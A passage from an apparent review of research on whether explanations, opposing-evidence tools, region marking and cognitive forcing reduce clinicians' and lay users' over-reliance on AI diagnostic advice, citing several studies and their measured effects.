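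A system could also give the reasons against a label. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that lists evidence for and against each possible diagnosis of a skin lesion, but leaves a fuller evaluation with experts for later work. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) proposes a similar tool that lets users correct the evidence and add diagnoses. The effect of these tools on over-reliance has yet to be measured.

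Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested a related idea with heat maps. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists looked for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays, first alone and then with heat maps for opposing diagnoses but no recommendation. Their accuracy rose by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, though less experienced users benefited less. The gain is encouraging, but some of it could come from seeing the X-rays a second time. The study also didn't compare opposing explanations with ordinary advice, so it can't show that they reduce over-reliance.

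The radiologists advised by GPT-4 accepted wrong advice most often when it came as a list of five diagnoses. Such a list offers alternatives but doesn't argue against the label. In a statement on that experiment, LMU Klinikum (2026), a university hospital in Munich, warns that short answers can also create misplaced confidence and recommends step-by-step explanations. When the diagnosis was wrong, however, these explanations did no better than short answers.

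Marking the region that a sentence describes should make the sentence easier to check. Participants in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) rated a written report with a box on the image at 4.18 out of 5 for understandability, compared with 3.70 for the report alone. The ratings don't measure whether the box helped anyone catch an error. The chest X-ray study provides some behavioural evidence, since clinicians handled wrong advice better with a sentence and a heat map than with a sentence alone.

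Answers about documents are easier to check. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), a system answered questions about pictures of documents and marked where it had found the answer. Participants could reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A reader can see at once whether the marked words answer the question, but a lay person can't tell from a box around a lung whether the lung is healthy.

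### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes users wait for advice or commit to an answer before seeing it. In an earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, it made participants less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept right advice. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so an app that let users choose a version might lose the benefit.

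The measures don't always work. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), when people make isolated decisions, the measures reduce uncritical acceptance of advice more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three such measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, whether people made a decision before or after seeing the advice made almost no difference to their final accuracy.

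Cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, but it does not make the advice easier to check. An experienced birder who has to name the bird first may remember a detail that contradicts the app. The walker, who can't tell a grebe from an albatross, can only guess, and is then no better able to judge the app's explanation.
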